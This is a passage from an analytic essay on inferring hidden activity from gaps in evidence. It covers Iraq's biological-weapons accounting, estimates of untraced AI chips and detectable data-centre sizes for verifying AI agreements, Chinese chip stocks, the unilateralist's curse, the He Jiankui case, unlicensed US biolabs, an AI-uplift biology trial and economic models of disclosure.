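Eleven days later, on 1 July, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons. In August General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan. He had been in charge of the weapons programmes. On 17 August Iraq admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). UNSCOM's April conclusion had been correct, but it had understated how far the programme had gone.

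The confession did not settle the quantities. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its July figures for production and medium use to explain the missing tonnes UNSCOM had described in April. Once inspectors publish a gap, the other side can write an account that fits it, so figures that then add up are weak evidence that the account is true.

The supply figure was uncertain too. In February 1995, The Spokesman-Review reported imports of some 33 tons in 1988 and 1989, while The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* gives 42 tonnes for all imports before 1991. With 22 tonnes in storage, the gap could be about 11 to 20 tonnes. UNSCOM's conclusion did not depend on the exact figure, since any of these amounts was far more than the hospitals could have used. Some of UNSCOM's evidence of supply came from outside Iraq. According to JTA, Israel provided copies of documents on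 a British company's sale of 10 tons of medium.

### Anthrax in 2003

Iraq said that it had destroyed many of its weapons in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present, and had also destroyed most of the records. UNSCOM therefore had to try to account for the weapons without records to confirm the largest disposal. In its January 1999 report, included in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), UNSCOM declined to give a material balance for biological weapons because there was "no firm basis for either side of such a balance".

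The accounting for other weapons also had gaps. Iraq said that shortly after the war it had "lost" 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent. In July 1998 an inspector found a document indicating that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. UNSCOM concluded only that it no longer had a reliable starting figure, though someone assuming the worst could have concluded that Iraq was hiding 6,000 bombs.

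Iraq had also given false figures for reasons other than keeping weapons. In 1992 it declared that it had destroyed 89 missiles, but it had destroyed only 83. UNSCOM found that Iraq had added the other six to hide that it had been making its own missile engines. Inspectors were right to distrust the declaration, but the discrepancy did not mean that Iraq still had six missiles.

UN inspectors were out of Iraq from the end of 1998 until 27 November 2002. By then a new commission, UNMOVIC, had replaced UNSCOM. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) set out what remained unexplained. It is dated 6 March, two weeks before the American-led invasion.

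Iraq had declared making 8,445 litres of anthrax. UNMOVIC had information that Iraq's total stock of biological agent in 1991 was 7,000 litres larger than declared, and thought the extra was probably all anthrax. Iraq had enough equipment to make that much in the first two weeks of January 1991, and it had declared lost or stolen slightly more of one ingredient than this would have required. UNMOVIC also had information that Iraq had moved its bulk agent, including about 10,000 litres of anthrax, away from Al Hakam before the war. Iraq claimed to have destroyed the agent at Al Hakam in July or August 1991. UNMOVIC found this improbable, because Iraq was then removing traces of the programme from the site and expected inspectors at any time. It concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had not been destroyed and "may still exist".

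American intelligence agencies went further. They judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and probably had a stockpile of up to 500 metric tons. Besides accounting, they relied on sources such as Curveball, an Iraqi informant handled by German intelligence. Hansen (2011) recounts in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation* that the agencies had not resolved doubts about his reliability when the American government used his information at the UN.

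After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a search team led by the CIA, found no stockpiles of biological agent and no substantial chemical stockpile. A few old, abandoned chemical munitions turned up, according to the group's chapter on chemical weapons. The group judged that Saddam wanted to rebuild Iraq's weapons capability, which had been "essentially destroyed in 1991", after sanctions ended. Iraq appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons and bulk agent in 1991 and 1992, although it kept a research programme until 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's summary of the findings.

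Much of UNMOVIC's reasoning about the anthrax was right, even though Iraq no longer had any. A former member of the programme told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq had made much more anthrax before the war than it declared, using about 550 kilograms of medium that it had reported as lost. An Iraqi formerly involved in the research said that production at Al Hakam had continued until the day before the war began. Iraq also lied about how it got rid of the anthrax, so UNMOVIC was right to doubt its account. Rihab Taha, a leading scientist in the programme, told American interrogators that her team had dumped the anthrax in 1991 almost at the gates of one of Saddam's palaces. According to The Washington Times (2005), they never told the inspectors because they were afraid of how Saddam would react.

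In 1995 the question was whether Iraq had ever made biological agents, and missing growth medium was evidence that it had. By 2003 the question was whether Iraq still had them. The missing medium was much weaker evidence of that, because making the agents uses up medium whether or not they survive. Hidden activity did account for part of the gap, but it had taken place twelve years earlier.

The ratio used earlier for secrecy also applies to missing records. Iraq would have had no genuine records of destroying its anthrax whether it had kept the anthrax or frightened scientists had dumped it without telling anyone. Since missing records were about equally likely in both cases, they should have barely changed anyone's estimate of the chance that Iraq still had the anthrax. That estimate could reasonably have been high already, because Iraq had misled inspectors for four years.

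In 1995 inspectors could also test a specific innocent explanation. They checked the story about hospitals against the drum sizes, the types of medium and the ministry's other purchases, and it failed every comparison. In 2003 they had no comparable way to test the explanation that Iraq had destroyed its anthrax in secret. UNSCOM had found live anthrax at the declared disposal site, but this could not show how much Iraq had poured away or when. In February 2003 Iraq suggested examining the site with advanced technology, but UNMOVIC was unsure that even this would settle the matter.

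The Security Council had sensibly put the burden of proof on Iraq, which controlled the evidence. UNSCOM warned that reversing the burden would create a high risk of serious error. Under this rule, Iraq remained in breach of its obligations if it could not prove that it had destroyed something. But an inability to prove destruction is only weak evidence that the thing still exists. A British inquiry later found that worst-case estimates about Iraq lost their caveats as officials passed them on.

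### Counting AI chips

Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, so an observer can try to estimate the maximum size of secret AI projects by counting chips. Chips are easier to count than Iraq's growth medium was, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory they need.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use such a count to examine whether governments could enforce an agreement limiting AI development. They start from figures by the research group Epoch AI, which they report has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to Chinese buyers and 3.36 million belong to others, some known smaller companies and some unknown.

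Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures computing power rather than counting physical chips. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch divides the number of operations per second that a chip can perform by the number an H100 can, then multiplies by how many of those chips exist. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The total is in the same unit, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes Google's 5 million H100-equivalents as about a quarter of the world's capacity. The number of hidden chips could therefore be very different from the figure in H100-equivalents. For example, 1.5 million of the weaker H20 chips that Nvidia designed for China have only the power of about 224,000 H100s.

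Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster (a group of chips working together). The 4.5 million comes from a calculation, but the reduction to one million is their judgement about what someone could find out, so a cautious reader could use the larger figure. A hidden cluster would reach either limit only if every untraced chip were in the same secret place.

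Epoch's "traced" chips are also estimates, since its staff have not followed individual chips to their buyers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they take the share of revenue that Nvidia attributes to its largest customers, divide it between those customers using analysts' estimates, and check the results against what the customers spend. If they credited named owners with 5% too much, another 785,000 H100-equivalents would be unaccounted for, equal to more than three-quarters of the million that Koopmanschap and Barten end up with. As with the flour, a modest error in a large number makes a big difference to a small remainder. The figures also describe the end of 2025, so the limit will rise as companies install more chips unless tracing keeps up.

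A more serious problem is that Epoch tracks who owns chips, not what they are used for. It credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work on rented chips. Epoch has also identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the total. A company or government could therefore run a secret project on chips counted under a well-known name, and the limit on hidden clusters would not apply. Finding that project would require checks on the research itself.

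### What size of site can be seen

Hidden chips still need a building and electricity. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of how easily outsiders could notice sites of different sizes if nobody tried to hide them. The power figures assume about one megawatt per 1,000 H100-equivalents.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visibility from outside | How many data centres are at least this large |
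|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Readily detectable | Not estimated |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive outside | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much electricity as the clusters at the bottom of the table, so the comparison there has to include them as well as data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out if someone is actively hiding the site, although concealing one at the upper end would be difficult.

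The detection probability is lower for smaller sites. If a satellite search of a country finds no unexplained 100-megawatt site, that is good evidence that the country has none, but it is almost no evidence about one-megawatt sites. Hansen describes a similar problem with nuclear weapons. American intelligence developed its satellites and other technical methods to watch the Soviet Union's huge forces and factories, and they work less well against the small programmes of smaller countries.

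The 10-megawatt limit is less certain than the table suggests. It comes from one analysis using public information, in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. Four misses are too few to establish where the limit is. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have methods the public doesn't know about.

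How much this matters depends on what a hidden site could do. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in a number format commonly used for training, and we can assume a well-run cluster achieves 40% of that. A site with 10,000 of them would then complete a training run of 10^24 operations in three days, one of 10^25 in a month and one of 10^27 in about eight years. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements, of which one would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. Breaking the highest limit within a year would take around 80,000 H100-equivalents, and a site that large would be conspicuous, but a site too small for satellites to pick out could break the lowest limit within weeks.

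These calculations treat each site as a separate project, but Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several groups of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run as techniques for training across distant sites improve. Twenty such groups would have 100,000 chips in total, and each would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding secret data centres, and they think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites.

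In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They treat searching for hidden data centres, or for large scattered collections of chips, as separate from checking the sites a country has declared. Of their six main verification methods, the most readily available rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Satellite images are only a supplement. They say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. The same uncertainty made Grimes's model of secret-keeping hard to use.

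### Chinese chip stocks

The United States restricts the sale of powerful AI chips to China, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions. An observer could suspect that China has a secret stock large enough to rival the American companies.

Epoch estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include both.

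| Source of computing power | Middle estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The smuggling suspicions were well founded, and some estimates were too low. ChinaTalk's model first put the amount smuggled in 2025 at 240,000 H100-equivalents. That estimate rose 30%, to 312,000, after news of an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Since one story made that much difference, there may well be other shipments that nobody has reported.

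But even the worst case falls short of a rival stock. At 4.8 million, China would have access to slightly less computing power than Epoch credits to Google alone. The 4.8 million also combines worst cases in the way Lin described, since it adds the top ends of four ranges. Unless the errors all have the same cause, that sum is more extreme than the top of a 90% range for the total. Epoch AI also thought smuggling was unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to come close to the American companies.

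Smuggled chips also show that a gap can be much larger than the hidden activity inside it. Chipmakers sold these chips to somebody, so the world total already includes them, and many are probably among the 3.36 million H100-equivalents that belong to smaller or unknown owners. That category is about seven times as large as ChinaTalk's estimate of everything smuggled into China. It includes the chips of ordinary companies too small for Epoch to list, so counting all of it as contraband would greatly overstate smuggling.

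Chinese companies also use chips remotely, and these chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate. Their owners include cloud companies such as Oracle, which is building a large cluster in Malaysia for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Epoch counts Oracle's chips as Oracle's, so an observer who looked only at untraced chips would miss some of the computing power that Chinese companies use.

A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, separately estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its known AI models, and also got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Together the two estimates form a rough material balance with no gap between supply and use. This is some evidence against a huge secret project, which would have needed chips beyond those that the known models use. But the supply figure alone could be a million too high or two million too low, so a project using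 several hundred thousand H100-equivalents could easily fit within the error. ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within a factor of ten.

A secret cluster in China would also have to compete for scarce chips. ChinaTalk's estimate, excluding remote access, is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. A hidden cluster of 500,000 would use more than a quarter of them, at a time when Chinese companies were smuggling and renting chips to make up for a shortage. A cluster of 20,000 would use about 1%, and nobody counting from outside would notice. The available counts therefore make a very large secret project in China unlikely, but they provide almost no evidence about a small one.

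China's own factories are unlikely to change this quickly. Huawei, the country's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to a September estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

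## When many people could do it, is someone doing it?

When observers have almost no evidence about small projects, they often argue that because thousands of laboratories could do X, someone is probably doing it, even if hardly any of them would.

If each of N actors has probability p of doing X, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one does it is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of N laboratories has a probability p of doing X, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one does X is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes used the same formula for the chance that at least one of N people exposes a secret. With 1,000 laboratories and a p of 0.1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one is doing X, even though each laboratory is 99.9% likely to be innocent.

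Nobody knows p precisely enough to rely on this calculation. If p is 0.01%, the result drops to 9.5%, and if p is 1%, it is almost 100%. Few people could tell whether a typical laboratory has a one-in-1,000 or a one-in-10,000 chance of doing something forbidden, but only the first makes it probable that someone is doing it.

Even a high chance that someone is doing X is no reason to suspect a particular laboratory. When that chance is 63%, the chance that any one laboratory is doing X is still only 0.1%.

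### Shared causes

The formula also assumes that the actors are independent. In a class of 30 pupils who are each late on 3% of days, someone is late on 60% of days if they all travel separately. If they all take the same bus and are late only when it is, someone is late on only 3% of days.

Whether laboratories do X can also depend on a shared cause, such as whether X is feasible at all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that X is feasible, and that if it is, each of 1,000 laboratories has a 1% chance of doing it. The average p is still 0.1%, but the chance that someone is doing X is about 10%, rather than the 63% it would be if the laboratories were independent. The expected number of laboratories doing X is one in both cases, but with a shared cause there are most likely none, and if there are any, there are probably about ten.

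This also affects how much an observer can learn from seeing no sign of X. Suppose outsiders would notice half of any laboratories doing X, and have noticed none. If the laboratories are independent, the chance that someone is doing X unseen falls from 63% to 39%. If they all depend on whether X is feasible, it falls from 10% to less than 0.1%, because around ten laboratories would all have had to escape notice.

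Real laboratories are somewhere in between. They make their own decisions, but they read the same papers, buy from the same suppliers and often answer to the same funders. For a given average p, these shared influences make it less likely that anyone is doing X than the simple formula implies.

### The most optimistic person decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why p may not be tiny, even for something that nearly every scientist thinks is a bad idea.

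"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom could carry out a project alone. The project's true value to the world is V*, which is negative, so nobody should do it. But each person can only estimate that value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The chance that a given person goes ahead is p = 1 − F(−V*), where F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x.

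If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and V* is −1, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project is worthwhile. With four people there is an even chance that at least one goes ahead, and with twenty the chance is 97%. The group's average estimate may be accurate, but the person with the highest estimate decides what happens. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

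As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They could hold a vote, for example, or each could require a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, a person who knows that three others could also act should go ahead only if their own estimate is above one, rather than zero.

One objection is that many valuable things were done by people who ignored their peers. Most officials with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may historically have done more good than harm, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. The reply *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*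 defends acting alone more firmly.

An observer trying to work out whether someone is doing X does not need to decide whether mavericks are good or bad for the world. Either way, the opinion of most scientists is a poor guide to what the boldest one will do. But the model assumes that people's errors are independent. If they share the same information and mistakes, a lone optimist is less likely.

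### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the world learned that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos, and that twin girls had been born from them. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect cells.

Scientists had been arguing about this possibility for years. Junjiu Huang, a researcher in Guangzhou, reported the first use of CRISPR on human embryos in 2015. MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies* (2018) says of that experiment, "It could have been anyone. It was so easy." Jennifer Doudna, whose laboratory helped turn CRISPR into an editing tool, later suggested that edited babies had been inevitable from then on. That is easier to say in hindsight, but some people did predict it beforehand. He Jiankui himself told a conference in July 2017 that editing of the human germline (changes that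 children inherit) would happen "in the near future", without mentioning that his own trial had already begun.

A surprising number of people knew. Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist who worked for He Jiankui, counted about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what was going on before it became public, according to Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019). Among them were:

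- Stephen Quake, who had supervised He Jiankui at Stanford. Quake said that he discouraged the experiment and, when that failed, urged his former student to get proper ethical approval.
- Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, who objected to the experiment on medical grounds. On hearing of the pregnancy in April 2018, Mello replied that he would "rather not be kept in the loop on this".
- Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor, who spent more than half an hour in January 2018 explaining why the plan was wrong, and assumed that he had put a stop to it.
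- Michael Deem, He Jiankui's former doctoral adviser, who sat in on a meeting in June 2017 at which two couples agreed to take part. In 2022 the news outlet STAT reported that Deem had regularly received data from the trial, which Deem denies, according to Williams, in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*.

The secret lasted 17 months after that meeting. It came out when the reporter Antonio Regalado found descriptions of the project that He Jiankui had posted in a Chinese clinical trial registry. Grimes's model predicts such a long silence for a small group. Even with the FBI value, the highest of his three estimates of how readily people expose secrets, 60 people would have had only about a 2% chance of exposing this one in that time.

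Outsiders had little evidence of what He Jiankui was planning. In January 2017 he told a meeting in California about his work on mice, monkeys and embryos that could not develop, and said that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Doudna, who had helped to organise the meeting, had "no inkling" of his plans, partly because several other Chinese groups had already published similar work. As far as anyone knows, only He's group planned to produce babies, so anyone who suspected all of them would have been wrong about the rest.

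The case fits the unilateralist's curse in some ways. He Jiankui insisted that he had met all the criteria in two expert reports on germline editing, and he went ahead although several people he trusted told him not to. Talking to colleagues didn't help, because none of them could stop him. But the curse models people who want only the common good, and he had also been looking for investors in a company that would offer "genetic medical tourism". Chinese investigators accused him of seeking fame and profit.

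There may have been a shared cause as well. A 2017 report by a committee of the American national academies concluded that trials of germline editing "might be permitted" under strict conditions. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine, argues that this conclusion helped to produce He Jiankui's experiment. Several committee members disagree and point out that He Jiankui ignored the conditions. If Hurlbut is right, the report would have raised the probability of such an experiment at every laboratory in the field at once.

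### Clonaid and the embryo companies

In December 2002, a company called Clonaid announced the birth of the first cloned human, a girl called Eve. Clonaid was founded by a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created human life. Its claim was easy to believe for anyone who had reasoned that, with so many fertility clinics in the world, someone must be cloning people. Clonaid promised independent DNA tests but never produced results, and the claim remains unproven.

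An announcement like this is weak evidence, since a group that wanted publicity could have made it whether or not the baby existed. The argument from numbers was also weak, because all the clinics faced the same technical obstacle. In 2018, researchers in China reported the first monkeys cloned by the method that had produced Dolly the sheep in 1996. If nobody in 2002 knew how to clone a primate that way, the number of clinics that wanted to try made no difference.

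Companies have since begun to announce plans to edit embryos. In October 2025, Preventive said it had raised $30 million to study how to do so safely. The funding shows that some people with money want edited babies, so p is probably higher than the outcry of 2018 would suggest, but it is not evidence that anyone has secretly produced more of them.

### Reedley and Las Vegas

Officials discovered the unlicensed laboratory in Reedley only because an officer noticed a hose. How many others have gone unnoticed depends on the share of such laboratories that officials find, which cannot be estimated from one discovery. If they find one in ten, each discovery implies about ten laboratories in total, and if they find half, it implies two.

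Because the CDC tested nothing, the congressional inquiry could establish little about what was there. From the labels, the agency listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including tuberculosis and malaria, and placed them all in categories that pose a low risk to the wider community. According to the House Select Committee, the agency also noted that American laboratories had supplied many of them.

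Evidence disappeared as local officials cleared the building under a court order. They found a freezer marked "Ebola" and emailed the CDC on the afternoon of 6 July 2023, but they had destroyed its contents by the time the CDC replied the next morning. Nobody had a photograph of the label. A CDC official told Newsweek that the agency had no authority to investigate or seize samples there on its own. State health officials were due to remove and destroy the remaining materials in November 2026, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

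On 31 January 2026, police in Las Vegas searched a house after a tip that it contained a biological laboratory. Newsday (2026) reported that officials soon linked this second laboratory to the owner of the first. Some of the material had come from California. Because both sites had the same operator, the second adds almost nothing to an estimate of how many other operators there are.

The house was also easier to find than the warehouse had been. According to the Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026), a search of public records would have revealed the connection, and Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, said that local officials were "not surprised".

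This time the authorities did test some of what they found. Most of the items were consistent with parts for diagnostic test kits, KTNV reported. Some were older influenza samples, and genetic sequencing showed they were neither new nor engineered. These results are much better evidence than a list of labels. However, the first round of tests covered only 15 items, and investigators had collected 1,266 samples. If a tenth of the samples had been dangerous, 15 chosen at random would have missed all of them about a fifth of the time. Investigators probably chose the most suspicious ones, which would make the result more reassuring.

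Prosecutors had charged the property manager with illegally possessing a gun, a charge unrelated to what the samples were. They later asked the court to dismiss the case, according to *Feds drop case against man arrested in Las Vegas biolab investigation* (2026).

### Access and skill

The main objection to "someone must be doing it" is that far more people could do X in principle than in practice. An actor has to try and then succeed, so p is the chance of trying multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If one in 100 would try and one in 100 of those would succeed, p is one in 10,000.

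Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also spent four years trying to produce and spread two disease-causing agents. Outsiders discovered this only after the subway attack. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, found that the group never obtained virulent strains and apparently could not work properly with the strains it had. An observer who assumed that Aum secretly had working biological weapons would have been right that it was trying to make them but wrong that it had succeeded.

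A similar problem limited the sarin attack's death toll to 14. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the group had made enough sarin to kill far more people but released it ineffectively.

People with the skills to carry out a biological attack rarely try. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, but the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Suppose 200,000 people have earned such doctorates since then. If each had even a 0.01% chance of carrying out a deadlier attack, we would expect about 20 such attacks, so the true chance must be far lower. This estimate relies on deadly attacks being hard to miss, so it doesn't put the same limit on the chance of secret experiments that harm nobody.

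Researchers can test how much skill matters. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The participants worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet.

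Five people without AI (6.6%) and four with it (5.2%) completed the three core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any one AI model.

The most important result for the skill objection is that about 94% of the participants failed, even though their conditions were far easier than those of a secret project. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. Still, nine novices finished the core tasks within two months. Skill is therefore a serious barrier, but if enough people try, some will get past parts of it.

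### When tools improve

People who worry about AI reply that it will raise p. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the many-actors argument directly. He fears that there are many malicious people of ordinary ability, and that if AI gave them an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

The trial provides some support for this reply. People with AI got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining results across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or even slightly hindered people. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

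Suppose each of 1,000 independent actors starts with a probability of success, p, of 0.01%, and p rises in the same proportion. The chance that at least one succeeds would go from 9.5% to 13%, or to 23% at the top of the range. Those increases are noticeable, but they matter less than the uncertainty in the original estimate of p, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and current ones are much more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. But we can't tell from better scores on written tests how much p has risen. Transformer reports that OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The novices in the trial still did not become competent virologists.

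Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about trained people than about beginners. A virologist with a grudge needs help with fewer steps. Far fewer people have that training, so N is smaller, but each starts with a higher p, and a trial of novices cannot measure how much AI would raise that p.

AI is also a shared cause. Amodei's argument depends on whether a widely available model offers an easy way to kill millions, which is not a separate question for each malicious person. The chance that someone succeeds is then roughly the chance that such a model exists and malicious people can use it, as with the laboratories waiting to learn whether X is feasible. Once N is in the thousands, adding more people hardly changes that chance, but a safeguard that works on everyone who uses the model can change it a great deal. Such safeguards are harder to apply to specialised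 biological design tools, because most are open source and nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

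## When refusing to disclose counts as evidence

When a laboratory refuses a request to show its research, observers have more evidence than when nobody has asked, as in most of the examples so far. Similarly, a pupil who won't reveal an exam result has probably done badly, because pupils with good marks tend to mention them.

The strongest theoretical argument for assuming the worst comes from economic models of disclosure. In Milgrom's (1981) *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect any information that a salesman withholds about a product to be unfavourable. Grossman (1981) made a similar argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Economists call the result unraveling because the sellers with the most favourable information disclose it first, then the best of those still silent do the same, and so on.

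### How silence comes to mean the worst

Suppose every laboratory has a safety score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each laboratory knows its score, can prove it at no cost, and wants outsiders to think it is as high as possible. The outsiders know all this.

If nobody publishes a score, outsiders' best guess for any laboratory's score is the average, 50. Every laboratory above 50 then gains by publishing. Once those have published, the silent ones are spread from 0 to 50 and average 25, so the laboratories between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too. The average falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and keeps falling until outsiders assume that any silent laboratory scored 0.

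We can also find the stopping point directly. A laboratory whose score is exactly at the threshold, t, does equally well by publishing or keeping quiet, so t must equal the average score of the silent laboratories. Those scores are spread evenly from 0 to t, so their average is t/2. Therefore t = t/2, which means t is 0.

A vague answer doesn't help a laboratory hide its score. If it proves only that it scored "at least 60", outsiders will assume it scored exactly 60, because a laboratory that scored 70 would have proved that it scored at least 70.

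Earlier, the strength of secrecy as evidence depended on how many innocent laboratories were also secretive. Here none are, because every laboratory with anything good to show has shown it. A single refusal is therefore conclusive, even for an observer who had no suspicion beforehand.

### When proof is costly or impossible

Robert Verrecchia worked out in 1983 what happens when disclosure has a cost. Suppose publishing costs a laboratory the equivalent of 10 points of reputation. A laboratory at the threshold score, t, gets t − 10 by publishing and t/2, the average score below the threshold, by staying silent. These are equal when t is 20, so every laboratory below 20 stays silent, and the silent laboratories average 10. The threshold is twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 nobody publishes.

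In 1985 Ronald Dye considered actors that may have no proof to give. Suppose that half of 100 laboratories cannot prove their scores, and that outsiders cannot tell which half. Those 50 average 50. Of the other 50, about 29 score above 41 and publish, while 21 score below 41 and hide among the laboratories that have no choice. The 71 silent laboratories then average about 41, which is why the threshold settles there. In general, if a share u of laboratories cannot prove their scores, and this has nothing to do with how safe they are, silence means:

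100 × √u / (1 + √u)

For readers worried about the worst laboratories, the table also gives the chance that a silent laboratory is in the worst tenth, which the average does not show.

| Situation | What silence means on average | Chance that a silent laboratory is in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can prove its score for free | 0 | 100% |
| Proof costs 10 points | 10 | 50% |
| One in ten cannot prove its score | 24 | 32% |
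| Half cannot prove their scores | 41 | 14% |
| Nobody can prove its score | 50 | 10% |

The argument does not apply in the last row, where outsiders cannot check claims. Every laboratory will say it scored 100, so outsiders learn nothing from either that claim or silence. Much of what outsiders would like to know about research is hard to check in this way. For example, a laboratory can prove that it owns a working safety cabinet much more easily than it can prove that nobody had an accident last autumn.

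The table assumes that outsiders guess correctly. They could instead announce that they will treat every silent laboratory as a 0. If a laboratory loses 10 points by publishing, every laboratory above 10 will then publish. The rest average 5, so the rule is slightly harsh on them, but it brings out more information. If instead half the laboratories cannot prove their scores, all of those that can will publish. The silent laboratories will then average 50, which makes 0 a worse guess about them than it was before the announcement.

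In 2003 Iraq was like one of these laboratories without proof, because it had no genuine records of destroying its anthrax.

### Reasons to refuse

A harmless laboratory can have good reasons for refusing a request for information. A list of which pathogens it keeps in which freezer would help a thief. The laboratory's methods may be worth money to competitors, and AI companies give the same reason for some of their redactions. Staff medical records are private, and the law may forbid an employer to release them. Governments withhold intelligence to protect the people and methods that supplied it. Some actors refuse because agreeing once would make it harder to refuse the next request.

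Revealing trade secrets would cost a laboratory money, as disclosure does in Verrecchia's model, but the laboratory could still do it if clearing its name were worth enough. A legal ban or a lost file is closer to Dye's model, because the laboratory cannot disclose even if it wants to. Outsiders often can't tell these situations apart, and a guilty laboratory will offer whichever excuse sounds most convincing.

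The person asking can make a refusal more informative by removing some of the excuses. If a company won't publish its records because of trade secrets, an inspector could offer to read them on site and take no copies. If the objection is privacy, the inspector could accept records with the names removed. A company that still refuses needs another explanation, and its second refusal deserves more weight than the first.

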